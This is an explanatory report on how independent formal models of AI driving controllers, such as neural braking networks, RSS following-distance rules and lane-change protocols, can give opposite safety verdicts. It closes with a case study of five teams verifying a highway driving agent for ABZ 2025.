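# When independent formal models of one AI system disagree about its safety

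## What a formal safety verdict claims, and what counts as disagreement

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to settle whether a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Chip designers use it routinely, and programmers use it to look for bugs. Researchers have since extended it to neural networks, which are functions whose many numerical parameters are set by training rather than by a programmer. Verification aims to cover every case, not just those someone has run, and *System Design in the Era of IoT* (Sifakis, 2018) treats this exhaustiveness as the difference between verification and testing.

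A safety proof applies to a formal model, not to the physical car. A formal model is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, precise enough that one can prove or refute statements about it. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) write in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* that provable guarantees "relate to the model and not the actual system". Two teams can therefore model the same AI system differently and reach opposite answers about its safety, with no error in either proof. The answers may also differ because one team made a mistake.

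### A network that brakes a car

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, analysed an emergency braking system. A camera watches the road, a neural network turns each image into a braking force, and the car has to stop before it hits a stationary vehicle ahead. Two numbers describe the situation at any moment: the distance to the obstacle, from 0 to 60 metres, and the car's speed, from 0 to 30 metres per second. Twenty times a second the network picks a new braking force and the model updates both numbers:

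```
new distance = old distance − 0.05 × old speed
new speed    = old speed − 0.05 × deceleration
```

The deceleration follows from the braking force by a fixed linear rule. The camera is hard to model because nobody knows how to write down the set of all images it might deliver with a stopped car 5 metres ahead, in any weather and with any paintwork or background. Cai and colleagues avoided this problem by training a second network, an image generator, which takes the distance plus four numbers between −0.01 and 0.01 and draws a road scene. The four numbers stand for everything else that might alter the picture, and they can change at every step.

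The requirement is that the distance never reaches zero while the car is still moving. Cai and colleagues divided the range of starting situations into a grid of 100 by 100 cells and tried to determine whether each cell was safe. A cell is "safe" if the car stops short of the obstacle from every starting distance and speed within the cell, whatever values the four scene numbers take from then on, so the verdict covers infinitely many drives. They simulated 5,000 drives per cell and found crashes in 3,463 of the 10,000 cells. They proved another 2,669 safe and left the remaining 3,868 undecided.

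### The five parts of a verdict

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the standard procedure, in which a program takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and answers yes or no. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) uses the same arrangement and explains that the environment is written down separately to make the assumptions explicit. AI safety researchers use slightly different terms, such as the world model, safety specification and verifier in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Anyone comparing verdicts also needs the rules of meaning, which determine whether numbers are exact or rounded as in a computer, and whether time is continuous or moves in discrete steps, because two teams can differ on these without noticing. The five parts to compare are therefore the network as modelled, the environment model, the specification,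 the rules of meaning and the verifier.

A formal verdict covers the network only as it was when modelled. Cai and colleagues also analysed a second braking controller, built with transformer layers, and got different results, with crashes in 3,517 cells and proofs for 5,707. A proof about one controller doesn't apply to the other, or to the same controller after retraining. Seshia and colleagues list systems that keep learning as a separate difficulty.

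The environment model is the part of a formal model that fixes what the surroundings may do. For the braking car, it consists of one stationary obstacle, the motion rules above and the image generator. It includes no ice and no second car cutting in. To be cautious, modellers often allow the surroundings more freedom than they really have, which leads to spurious counterexamples. A counterexample is a concrete input or course of events in which the model violates its specification. It is spurious if it cannot occur in the real system, such as a crash that depends on a picture no camera would take. Seshia and colleagues expect this kind of caution to swamp the analysis of a car in rush-hour traffic with false alarms. If a model instead omits something real, verification can miss bugs, as *Sciduction* (2012) notes. Cai and colleagues say that safety with the image generator does not guarantee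 safety in the real world.

The specification defines exactly what "safe" means in a given verification. One possible specification for safe braking is "stop before the distance reaches zero". A team that required two metres of clearance could well find violations in cells that Cai and colleagues proved safe.

Specifications also differ in how much of the system's behaviour they cover. An open-loop property concerns a single output of the network for a range of inputs. For example, it might require the network to command at least half of full braking force for every image that the generator can draw at 5 metres. A closed-loop property concerns behaviour over time, as the network's outputs act on the world and change its next inputs. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) describes closed-loop verification as often the harder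 of the two, since the analysis has to follow the network and the physics through the loop many times. Neither kind of property implies the other. A network that brakes hard at 5 metres can still crash if it did nothing at 20 metres, and one that brakes gently but early may stop in time while failing the 5-metre check.

The rules of meaning are the part that teams most easily leave unstated. Most proofs about networks assume exact real numbers, but computers round after every operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example using SoftSign, a function that some networks use internally. SoftSign is x / (1 + |x|), and in exact arithmetic it never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit computer arithmetic it sometimes does. At 15 the result is 0.9375, and at roughly 15.000003 it is about 0.93749994. So a proof in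 exact arithmetic that SoftSign never decreases and a counterexample in 32-bit arithmetic are both correct.

For a whole network, the effect of rounding may be negligible. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a program that proves, in exact arithmetic, that no image within a set distance of a given image changes a classifier's answer. Murray searched for cases where this guarantee failed when the classifier ran in ordinary computer arithmetic. The search found failures for all three classifiers tried, at distances between roughly 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the standard distances for those classifiers, 0.141 to 0.3, it found no certified test image that failed. It did find some after Murray deliberately altered the networks to magnify their rounding errors, so the result is reassuring only for networks that nobody has tampered with.

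How a model represents time can change the stopping distance by an amount that a driver would notice. The braking model advances in steps of 0.05 seconds and computes the distance for each step from the speed at its start, which slightly overstates how far a braking car travels. In continuous time, a car that brakes from 20 metres per second at a constant 8 metres per second squared stops after 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres. In the stepwise model, it needs 50 steps and stops after 25.5 metres. If the obstacle is 25.3 metres ahead, the continuous model yields "safe" and the stepwise model yields "unsafe", even though neither contains a miscalculation.

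With the first four parts filled in, a "safe" verdict means that a particular property holds in a particular model of the system under particular assumptions. Whether to believe it depends on the fifth part.

### Safe, unsafe and unknown

A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute that a model meets its specification, and its verdict is safe, unsafe or unknown. It is sound if it never answers "safe" when the model is unsafe. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as complete if it answers "safe" whenever the model is safe. Either property is easy to achieve without the other. For example, a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A program that searches for crashes for a minute and answers "safe" if it finds none is complete, but its "safe" verdict guarantees nothing because it could have missed a crash.

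Some tools offer both soundness and completeness, within limits. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), PyRAT's developers describe their verifier as complete for one common type of network because it always reaches a true-or-false answer "given enough time", which may be longer than anyone will wait. Soundness is a property of the method on paper, and the program that implements it can still have bugs.

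Most "unknown" verdicts in the braking study come from abstraction, the use of a simplified stand-in for part of a system that is too complex to analyse directly. The method of Cai and colleagues records which grid cells the car might occupy, but not where in a cell it is. Suppose the car is almost at rest, nearly 60 metres from the obstacle. In one step it moves about a centimetre, which might carry it into the next cell. The analysis must then allow for the car being anywhere in that cell, including at the far edge, from which the next step might carry it into another cell. This repeats until the car appears to reach the obstacle. For the same car, road and requirement, rounding to whole cells at every step left Cai and colleagues unable to prove any cell safe, while rounding only after every second step gave 384 proofs, and after every third step 2,669.

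Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) later returned to the 3,868 open cells of the same braking model in *Closing the Loop* and proved 1,116 of them safe, leaving 2,752 open. For 1,105 of the 1,116, they did not need to analyse the network, because drag alone slows the car by some minimum at every step, and from those starting points it has room to roll to a halt even if the network never brakes. Each of the 1,116 cells now has an "unknown" from one team and a "safe" from another. This is not a disagreement, because "unknown" means that a method ran out of precision or time, which is compatible with either definite answer.

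The share of cases proved safe is therefore a poor measure of how safe a system is. When Cai and colleagues slowed the controller from twenty decisions a second to five, it became less safe but much easier to verify. Simulation found crashes in 4.4% more cells, yet the share of open cells fell from 38.7% to 3.5% because fewer steps meant less accumulated rounding.

### Contradictory and divergent verdicts

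Two verdicts are contradictory when different verifiers reach opposite definite answers to the same question, with the same network, environment model, specification and semantics (the rules of meaning). At least one of the verdicts is then wrong. Verdicts are divergent when they are opposite answers to questions that differ in environment, specification or semantics, in which case both may be right. The obstacle at 25.3 metres produces divergent verdicts.

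The distinction determines what an auditor should do next. This matters particularly in a third-party audit, where a body independent of the developer assesses the system and may have results from two teams. If the verdicts contradict each other, someone has made a mistake, and the auditor has to find it. The "unsafe" verdict is the place to start, because the auditor can replay a counterexample.

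When tools disagree in VNN-COMP, an annual contest for neural-network verifiers, the burden of proof falls on the tool that reports a violation (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The organisers run the network on that tool's counterexample and check the output. If the output confirms the violation, every tool that answered "safe" was wrong. If it doesn't, the "unsafe" verdict is unsupported, but the network is not thereby proved safe. An answer of "unknown" scores zero, while a correct verdict earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150.

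Rechecking the proofs doesn't help if the verdicts are divergent. The auditor has to find the assumption on which the two models differ and then ask which version fits the real car. This is quick for the 25.3-metre obstacle. Real cars move continuously, so the extra half metre is an artefact of the stepwise model, and on this point the "safe" verdict applies to the real car. Most cases take more investigation. One way to organise the search is cross-modelling, in which independent teams model the same system and someone compares their models and verdicts. Sometimes both assumptions describe real conditions, such as a dry road and an icy one, and then the auditor's finding has to be conditional too.

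Tools can receive the same files and still answer different questions. VNN-COMP gives every tool the same network and specification files, but earlier editions accepted counterexamples that met the specification's constraints only within a small numerical tolerance, to allow for rounding. Ladner and colleagues point out that this relaxes the specification, so one tool could prove the original property, another could find a violation of the relaxed one, and both would count as correct. The 2026 rules mostly fixed this. The input must now satisfy the original constraints exactly. If the network's output satisfies them only to within 10⁻⁴, the tool keeps its points, but the organisers cannot use its answer to mark down tools that answered "safe". Ladner and colleagues concede that results extremely close to the boundary can still change with the details of how the network is run.

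An auditor who receives only the word "safe" cannot do any of this sorting. In *Verification of the learned model*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson advise developers to clearly identify the limitations and assumptions of verification results. This is good practice even for a single verdict, and without it an auditor cannot tell whether two opposite verdicts conflict.

Several kinds of evidence bear on such disagreements, and they differ in how independent the teams were and how similar their questions were. Mathematical theory involves no teams and shows what can happen, but not how often. Case reports cover systems that several groups modelled separately. For example, *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) models continuous motion explicitly for a highway driving agent and contrasts this with another team's model. In such cases, the questions differ as well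 as the teams. Controlled tests like VNN-COMP keep the question nearly fixed but compare programs, so they reveal little about the choices people make when they build a model. Experiments with independent analysts study those choices directly. No published trial appears to have given blinded, independent teams one AI system and one fixed question and then compared their verdicts.

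## Theory: how two correct proofs can give opposite verdicts

A formal model permits some sequences of events and rules out others. A "safe" verdict means that none of the permitted sequences breaks the specification. Whether a proof about one model also holds for another therefore depends on which of the two permits more.

Suppose that in two models, A and B, one car follows another. In A the front car can brake only gently, while in B it can brake gently or hard, so B includes every behavior in A and more. If no behavior in B leads to a crash, then none in A does either. But a proof that A is safe doesn't show that B is safe, because it covers only gentle braking. A crash in A is also a counterexample to safety in B, but a crash in B may depend on hard braking, which A rules out.

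Let S be the set of all courses of events that meet the specification. The system is safe in B if everything B permits is in S. B permits everything A permits, so a system that is safe in B is also safe in A. A stricter specification makes S smaller, so a proof that a car always stops two metres short of an obstacle also proves that it never hits the obstacle, but not the reverse.

| Change | Does a "safe" verdict carry over? | Does a counterexample carry over? |
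|---|---|---|
| The surroundings may do less | Yes | Not always |
| The surroundings may do more | Not always | Yes |
| The specification becomes looser | Yes | Not always |
| The specification becomes stricter | Not always | Yes |

Engineers use this rule deliberately. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) described a car's controller as a range of permitted accelerations and proved that no choice within the range causes a collision. They then narrowed the range to a single controller and translated it into Python code. The narrower version is a refinement, meaning that every state it can reach is also reachable in the original, so the proof covers it too. If they had skipped the proof and found a crash by testing the code, that crash would have been possible in the original model as well.

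### A worked example: the safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of mathematical driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, published at the driving-technology company Mobileye. One rule fixes how far a car must stay behind another so that it can stop in time if the front car suddenly brakes:

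```
gap = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_r) − v_f² / (2·b_f)
```

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f, and ρ is the time the rear car takes to respond. During that time it may accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b_r or more, while the front car brakes at b_f or less. The first two terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it responds. The third is the distance it then needs to stop from its increased speed, and the last is the distance the front car covers before it stops.

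Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The rear car takes 1 second to respond and may accelerate at up to 5 metres per second squared during that second, while the front car may brake at up to 5. In the worst case, the rear car covers 30 + 2.5 = 32.5 metres and reaches 35 metres per second before it responds. The front car stops after 30² / 10 = 90 metres. If the rear car then brakes at 5, it needs another 35² / 10 = 122.5 metres, and the required gap is 32.5 + 122.5 − 90 = 65 metres. If it brakes at only 3, it needs 35² / 6 ≈ 204.2 metres, and the required gap is about 147 metres.

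A gap of 100 metres is therefore safe in one model and unsafe in the other, and both calculations are correct. The one-direction rule applies here too, because the model in which the rear car brakes at 3 or more includes every car that brakes at 5 or more. A gap of 150 metres is safe in the first model, so it is also safe in the second.

Mathematics cannot determine which braking figure to use. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) lists overheated brakes, puddle splash and worn tyres among the things that can leave a car with less braking than expected. The front car's figure is no easier to determine, and if that car can brake at 8 m/s² instead of 5, the safe distance grows from 65 metres to 98.75. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors treat such figures as assumptions that drivers may make about each other, and they want regulators to set them. Koopman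 and colleagues would divide driving conditions into narrow regions and prove safety separately in each. It would then be uncertain whether the car has correctly identified the region it is in.

Two models often each cover cases that the other leaves out. Suppose one team assumes a slow response of 1.5 seconds and good rear brakes (5), and another assumes a quick response of 0.5 seconds and poor brakes (3), with everything else as before. The required gaps are 101.25 and about 101.7 metres, so both teams would pass a gap of 110 metres. But a car with the slow response and the poor brakes needs 195 metres. Neither team considered that car, so their agreement is no evidence that 110 metres is safe for it.

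### Abstractions and false alarms

Many abstractions add behaviour, because leaving out a detail means allowing for every value it might have. Suppose a simpler rule ignores the front car's speed. It must then allow for a stationary front car, which removes the last term of the formula. With good brakes, the required gap rises from 65 metres to 32.5 + 122.5 = 155 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reach the same rule by letting the front car's braking rate go to infinity, and they reject it because normal traffic could not flow.

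At a gap of 100 metres, this simplified model produces a crash into a stationary car. In the original model the car ahead is moving at 30 metres per second, so the counterexample is spurious. A "safe" verdict from the simplified model, for instance at 160 metres, also holds in the original. A rule based on the simplified model can still be useful as a cautious fallback. *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, by Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues, uses a similar rule as the more cautious of two braking strategies.

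*Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) describes an automatic procedure that uses this asymmetry. A program builds a coarse abstraction and checks it. If the abstraction is safe, so is the original system. If the check finds a counterexample, the program tests whether the original system could produce it. If not, the program restores enough detail to exclude that counterexample and checks again. In the car example, it would restore the front car's speed.

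An "unsafe" verdict from an abstraction does not refute another team's proof until someone has tested the counterexample on that team's model.

### Different requirements

Teams can also agree on the cars and the road but define safe driving differently. A common alternative to RSS uses the time to collision, the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking* (Tran, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) requires the time to collision to stay at or above 2 seconds.

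One car follows another at a distance of 50 metres, both travelling at 30 metres per second. The gap is not closing, so they would never collide at their current speeds, and they satisfy the rule that time to collision must be at least 2 seconds. They violate the RSS rule, which requires a gap of 65 metres if both cars brake at 5 m/s².

The difference shows when the front car brakes fully. One second later, the gap is 45 metres and closing at 10 metres per second. Both cars now brake equally hard, so the gap keeps closing at that speed. The cars first break the 2-second rule 3.5 seconds after the front car starts braking, when 20 metres are left. By then the rear car has been braking at 5 metres per second squared for 2.5 seconds, and it hits the front car two seconds later.

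With these figures, the RSS rule is stricter at every speed. Its formula simplifies to 0.1·(v_r² − v_f²) + 2·v_r + 5. When the rear car is faster, this is always more than the 2·(v_r − v_f) that the 2-second rule requires. Otherwise, the 2-second rule requires no gap. A proof that a car always keeps the RSS gap therefore also proves that it obeys the 2-second rule.

This ordering depends on the parameters. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) quotes sample values of 0.3 seconds for the response time, 2 m/s² for acceleration, 4 m/s² for the rear car's braking and 8 m/s² for the front car's braking. With these values, a car approaching a stationary one at 5 metres per second needs a gap of 5.5 metres under the RSS rule and 10 metres under the 2-second rule. A gap of 8 metres therefore satisfies the RSS rule but violates the 2-second rule.

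Two models can also use the same name for different requirements. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa, 2024) defines an "RSS safety distance" without the response-time terms. For two cars travelling at 30 metres per second that both brake at 5 metres per second squared, this distance is zero, whereas including those terms gives 65 metres. The paper accounts for the delay elsewhere. For example, in its model of a car stopping at a target, the rule for handing control to the backup controller assumes full acceleration for the next two cycles. Comparing only the two distances would therefore suggest a disagreement that may not exist.

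### A formula outside its assumptions

If the front car brakes at no more than 2 m/s² and the rear car at 5 m/s², with everything else as in the first example, the front car needs 30² / 4 = 225 metres to stop. The formula gives 32.5 + 122.5 − 225 = −70, so the required gap is zero. Two cars could apparently drive bumper to bumper at 108 km/h, even though the rear one takes a second to respond.

Direct calculation gives a different required gap, about 11.7 metres. In the first second the rear car covers 32.5 metres and the front car 29, so the gap shrinks by 3.5 metres. The rear car is then moving at 35 metres per second and the front car at 28. This difference of 7 metres per second falls by 5 − 2 = 3 metres per second each second, so it reaches zero after another 2.33 seconds. In that time the gap shrinks by another 7² / (2 × 3) ≈ 8.17 metres. After that the rear car is slower and the gap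 grows.

The formula misses this because it compares only where the two cars stop. That comparison is valid when the rear car brakes less hard than the front one, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume in their proof. After the cars' speeds become equal, the front car is slower, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The smallest gap must therefore occur at the start or the end. Hasuo calls the braking assumption "crucial". Equal braking, as in the 65-metre example, falls just outside it, but the formula still holds there because the gap shrinks all the way to the end. When the rear car has the better brakes, the smallest gap can occur midway.

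Koopman and colleagues identified these midway collisions and added equations for them, which also give 11.7 metres here. The machine-checked treatment in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* (Rizaldi and Immler, 2026) has a separate formula for them, which applies when the rear car is faster, brakes harder and would stop sooner than the front car. The required gap is the square of the speed difference divided by twice the difference in braking. This gives the 8.17 metres above, which is the gap needed once the response time has passed.

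### Vacuous proofs

This example doesn't refute the theorem behind the formula. Strauss and Mitsch state the theorem as an implication that if certain conditions hold at the start, the cars will not collide. One condition is that the rear car's guaranteed braking is weaker than the front car's maximum. With 5 for the rear car and 2 for the front, that condition is false, and an implication with a false condition is true whether or not its conclusion is. A theorem prover given these numbers could therefore correctly confirm the statement even though the cars could still crash.

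A proof is vacuous when it succeeds because the assumptions exclude every case in which something could go wrong. This can happen unnoticed because of the one-direction rule. Each added assumption removes possible courses of events, which never turns a "safe" verdict into an "unsafe" one. If two assumptions contradict each other, no courses of events remain, so every specification holds.

According to Purandare and Somenzi's *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, one sign that a property holds vacuously is that it still holds when strengthened. In a model whose front car never brakes, the requirement "whenever the front car brakes, the rear car stops in time" holds, but so does "whenever the front car brakes, the rear car stops within one centimetre". Vacuous results often point to a fault in the model or the requirement, although *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites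 studies in which engineers did not regard every vacuity they found as a problem.

Assumptions can also leave a proof with some content but little value. Suppose a proof assumes that the front car always keeps its speed of 30 metres per second. The rear car gains 2.5 metres during the response second and another 5² / 10 = 2.5 metres while it slows back to 30 metres per second, so any gap above 5 metres is safe. The proof is correct and covers real motion, but it leaves out braking by the front car, which is the reason for keeping a following distance.

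Every model of traffic has to exclude something. Hasuo excludes the possibility that a comet hits the front car and stops it instantly. Few people would object to that, but the assumption that the front car never brakes won't hold on any road.

### Lane changes, in turn or at once

Changing the rules of meaning can also reverse a verdict, even when every car runs the same controller. *Synthesizing and Verifying Controllers for Multi-Lane Traffic Maneuvers* (Bochmann, Hilscher and colleagues) studies a motorway on which each car reserves the stretch of lane from its current position to the point where it could stop. The paper defines the road as safe if no two cars' reservations ever overlap, which is stricter than requiring that there be no crashes.

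In the simplest controller, a car that wants to change lanes checks whether anyone has reserved the space and, if not, reserves it. Suppose two cars are level with each other in the outer lanes of a three-lane road, and both want the middle lane. If the model lets only one car act at a time, one reserves the space, the other finds it taken, and the controller is safe. If the model lets cars act at the same moment, both can find the space free and reserve it, so the controller is unsafe.

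Extra conditions on the simple controller can't prevent the double reservation unless they forbid reservations altogether, because neither car can know that the other is about to act. Bochmann and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that cars deciding independently will act in turn, so on this point the "unsafe" verdict is the relevant one for real roads.

An earlier study proposed a controller that avoids the problem with an extra step. The car first claims the space, much as a driver uses the turn signal. It then checks for other cars' claims as well as their reservations. If any of them overlaps its own claim, the car withdraws the claim and waits a random time before trying again. Otherwise it turns the claim into a reservation. The earlier safety proof had assumed that cars act one at a time. Bochmann and colleagues showed that the protocol also prevents two lane-changing cars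 from reserving the same space when they act at the same time.

They also found a risk that arises only when events are simultaneous. A fast car already in the middle lane may come within range at the exact moment another car makes its reservation. To prevent this, they add a safety margin around each reservation, whose size depends on how much the cars' speeds differ and how long a car takes to read the others' reservations. Each claim must also last long enough for every nearby car to see it, which they assume in their model. A team that modelled slow or lost messages might therefore find a violation in the improved protocol too.

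The model with simultaneous moves also lets a car do nothing in any step, so it includes every sequence in which cars act one at a time. By the one-direction rule, a proof in that model holds for both models.

### When one of the verdicts must be wrong

Because the first four parts are the same for both teams, their models permit the same courses of events. Either at least one of these breaks the specification or none does, so contradictory verdicts cannot both be right. The mistake must be in the verifier (the fifth part) or in a proof done by hand. If both teams used the same verifier, at least one of the runs went wrong.

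Hand derivations can also contain errors. *Minimum safe distance* (Braun, 2018) corrects a small error in the original derivation of the RSS distance. An engineer at a car-parts company had spotted the error and posted it on LinkedIn.

A counterexample that can be replayed step by step settles such a dispute. In the example with the 100-metre gap, both teams might allow rear braking as weak as 3, yet one reports "safe" and the other reports a crash. After one second the rear car has covered 32.5 metres and is moving at 35 metres per second. After six seconds the front car has stopped, 190 metres from where the rear car started. The rear car is at 170 metres and still moving at 20 metres per second. It needs 20² / 6 ≈ 67 metres to stop but has only 20. Anyone can check these steps with a calculator. If each step obeys the rules that both teams accepted, the "safe" verdict is wrong, however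 long its proof is.

If the "safe" team had required rear braking of at least 5, the replay would fail in their model after one second, when the rear car starts to brake at 3. The two verdicts would then be divergent, and the teams would know which assumption to check on the test track.

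## Case report: five teams and one highway driving agent

The organisers of ABZ 2025, a formal modelling conference in Düsseldorf, asked researchers to model a car that an AI agent drives along a highway and to keep it from crashing. Leuschel, Vu and Rutenkolk wrote the task description, which came with a traffic simulator and several trained driving agents. The conference proceedings, *Rigorous State-Based Methods* (Leuschel and Ishikawa, 2025), contain papers by five teams that took on the task. The teams worked separately from the same material, so the differences between their models come from their own choices.

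### What the organisers supplied

The document describes a road on which all cars travel in the same direction and the number of lanes stays fixed. The controlled car observes the traffic once per cycle and takes one of five actions: go faster, go slower, keep its speed ("idle"), or move one lane left or right. It sticks to that action until the next cycle, while the other cars may change their behavior at any moment. The main requirement is that there are no collisions. The document also gives values for parameters such as car length and top speed, and suggests the RSS formula for the safe following distance.

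The organisers' repository, *ABZ 2025 Case Study*, adds example scenes, most of them simple, such as closing in on a slower car and braking. In one scene, the controlled car is in the left-most lane, another car is in the right-most lane, and both decide to move to the centre. A model with simultaneous moves and a model with turn-taking can give opposite verdicts in this situation.

The simulator is highway-env, which Leurent published in 2018. The agent receives its own position and speed and those of the four closest cars ahead within 200 metres. The other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that traffic researchers devised to study congestion. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) also uses highway-env, but in its set-up the other cars react to the controlled car only once it enters their lane.

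The agents are neural networks that learned by trial and error in the simulator. The organisers supplied an ordinary agent and an adversarial one for each road, single-lane and multi-lane. Training penalised the ordinary agents for collisions and rewarded them for speed and keeping right. It rewarded the adversarial agents for collisions, speed and frequent lane changes.

Every team therefore had two descriptions of the same road, one in the document and one in the simulator's code, and no guarantee that they matched.

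### Five ways to pose the problem

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology proved an abstract controller safe and then checked neural networks against it. Bombarda and colleagues at the University of Bergamo built an enforcer, a small program that sits between the agent and the car and replaces actions it classifies as dangerous. *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking*, from the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (JAIST), describes a similar safeguard, called a shield, but this one runs a new verification before every action.

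In *On The Road Again (Safely)*, Betancourt and Castiglioni (2025) at Eindhoven wrote their own driver in STARK, a tool for analysing systems under uncertainty. The remaining paper is *Polychronous RSS in a Process-Algebraic Framework*. Process algebra describes a system as processes that run side by side and interact, and "polychronous" means that they run on more than one clock. The same group had earlier published machine-checked work on autonomous cars, including *Modelling and Proving Safety in Autonomous Cars Scenarios in HOL-CSP* (Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff, 2021).

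| Team | Method | Meaning of "safe" | Assumed surroundings | Driver examined | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karlsruhe | Proof in KeYmaera X, then exhaustive checks of networks | No collision, for unlimited time | The other car may accelerate or brake at any moment, within physical limits | An abstract controller and two networks that the team trained | Abstract controller safe, both networks unsafe |
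| Bergamo | Asmeta model of an enforcer, then simulation | Proof: the enforcer issues the right command. Simulation: no crash | The organisers' simulated traffic | The supplied agents, with and without the enforcer | Commands proved correct; 210 crashes without the enforcer, 1 with it |
| JAIST | Online model checking | Time to collision never below 2 seconds | Modelled motion of all cars up to the next check | Several learned agents behind a shield | The shield effectively prevents collisions |
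| Eindhoven | Statistical model checking in STARK | Behaviour that withstands disturbances | Unpredictable traffic | The team's own STARK driver | An analysis of that driver's robustness; learned agents only discussed |
| Process algebra | Formal model of RSS | No collision | In the group's earlier proofs, every car follows RSS | The RSS driving strategy | In the earlier proofs, no collision occurs |

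Only the Karlsruhe team searched a neural network exhaustively for unsafe decisions, and the network it searched was not one of those supplied. This was because of what the team found when it tried to connect its proof to the simulator.

### A proof for an abstract driver

The Karlsruhe model has two cars in one lane. The other car may pick any acceleration within its physical limits, as often as it likes. The controlled car must reconsider its own acceleration at least every T seconds, though it need not do so at regular intervals, and its brakes may be stronger at some moments than at others. When it drives behind, the proof rests on one condition:

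```
x_r + v_r²/(2·b_r) + L  <  x_f + v_f²/(2·b_f)
```

Here x_r and x_f are the positions of the rear and front cars, v_r and v_f are their speeds, and L is the length of a car. The rear car can always brake at a rate of at least b_r, and the front car can brake at a rate of at most b_f. The condition means that if both cars braked now, they would stop without touching.

Prebet and colleagues showed that if the condition holds at the start of a cycle, the controller can always preserve it by braking. Any other action is allowed only if it leaves enough room to brake in the next cycle. The condition therefore still holds at the end of each cycle, so the guarantee covers trips of any length. They also left T, the speeds and the braking rates as symbols, so the proof holds for every combination of values within the stated limits.

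With the figures from the earlier RSS example, in which both cars travel at 30 metres per second and brake equally hard, the Karlsruhe rule permits accelerating only if the gap between the bumpers exceeds the same 65 metres. Keeping the same speed requires more than 30 metres, and braking is always permitted. The Karlsruhe rule uses the acceleration the controller has chosen, whereas RSS uses the maximum.

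This reduces a closed-loop property, safety over an endless drive, to an open-loop property of single decisions, which a program can check by analysing the network alone. A network is safe if it picks a permitted action in every situation that satisfies the stopping condition. The reduction is valid only if the "brake" action has the same effect in the simulator as in the proof.

### A "slower" command that can speed the car up

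According to the organisers' document, the "slower" command always decelerates the car unless it has already stopped. In the simulator, with the settings used for the supplied agents, the command instead lowers a target speed by 5 metres per second. A separate low-level controller then adjusts the acceleration to bring the car to that target.

Prebet and colleagues describe a car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target speed of 20. The agent commands "slower", the target drops to 15, and the car accelerates until it reaches 15. They also pointed out in their conference talk that "faster" makes the car brake if the raised target is still below its current speed.

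The theorem therefore did not apply to the supplied agents, because its fallback is to brake and they had no action that reliably did so. The team changed a setting in the simulator rather than rebuild its model around target speeds. With the new setting, the three single-lane actions directly mean full braking, no acceleration and full acceleration, which is closer to the document. The team then trained new networks with the organisers' scripts. The setting is still easy to get wrong, because it takes a pair of numbers, the lowest and highest acceleration. If someone supplies a list of the desired accelerations instead, the simulator interpolates between the first two entries without warning.

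The simulator and the formal model also differed in other ways. The simulator occasionally produced speeds below zero or above the stated maximum. One of the safeguards the team tried on its networks is meant to step in only while the traffic behaves as the formal model permits. Early experiments showed that this check would have switched the safeguard off in most situations, so the team relaxed the check.

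### Two networks that passed their tests

The first Karlsruhe network had two layers of 256 neurons and drove 1,000 simulated trips in the default traffic without a crash. The team then ran NCubeV, a verifier that can list every part of the input space in which a network violates its specification. For the case with one car ahead, NCubeV returned 14,917 counterexample regions after 3.6 hours. Each region is a set of situations in which the network takes an action the proof does not permit.

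An action that the proof forbids does not always lead to a crash, because the car in front may never brake. To see which violations were dangerous in practice, the team ran simulations from sample points in the regions. In the default traffic they found 538 crashes, and the agent could have avoided all of them by braking. When the front car made an emergency stop, they found 3,593 crashes. The difference is an example of the one-direction rule. The formal model allows the front car more freedom than the default traffic does, so many of its counterexamples do not lead to crashes in that traffic.

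The team also tested the same network from random starting points that all satisfied the stopping condition. It crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs behind a car that braked hard, compared with none in the default traffic. This is the cleanest comparison in the case study, because the network and the definition of a crash stayed the same. However, in the hard-braking runs the controlled car's own brakes were also limited to the weakest rate that the document allows, and the published figures don't separate this effect from that of the front car's braking.

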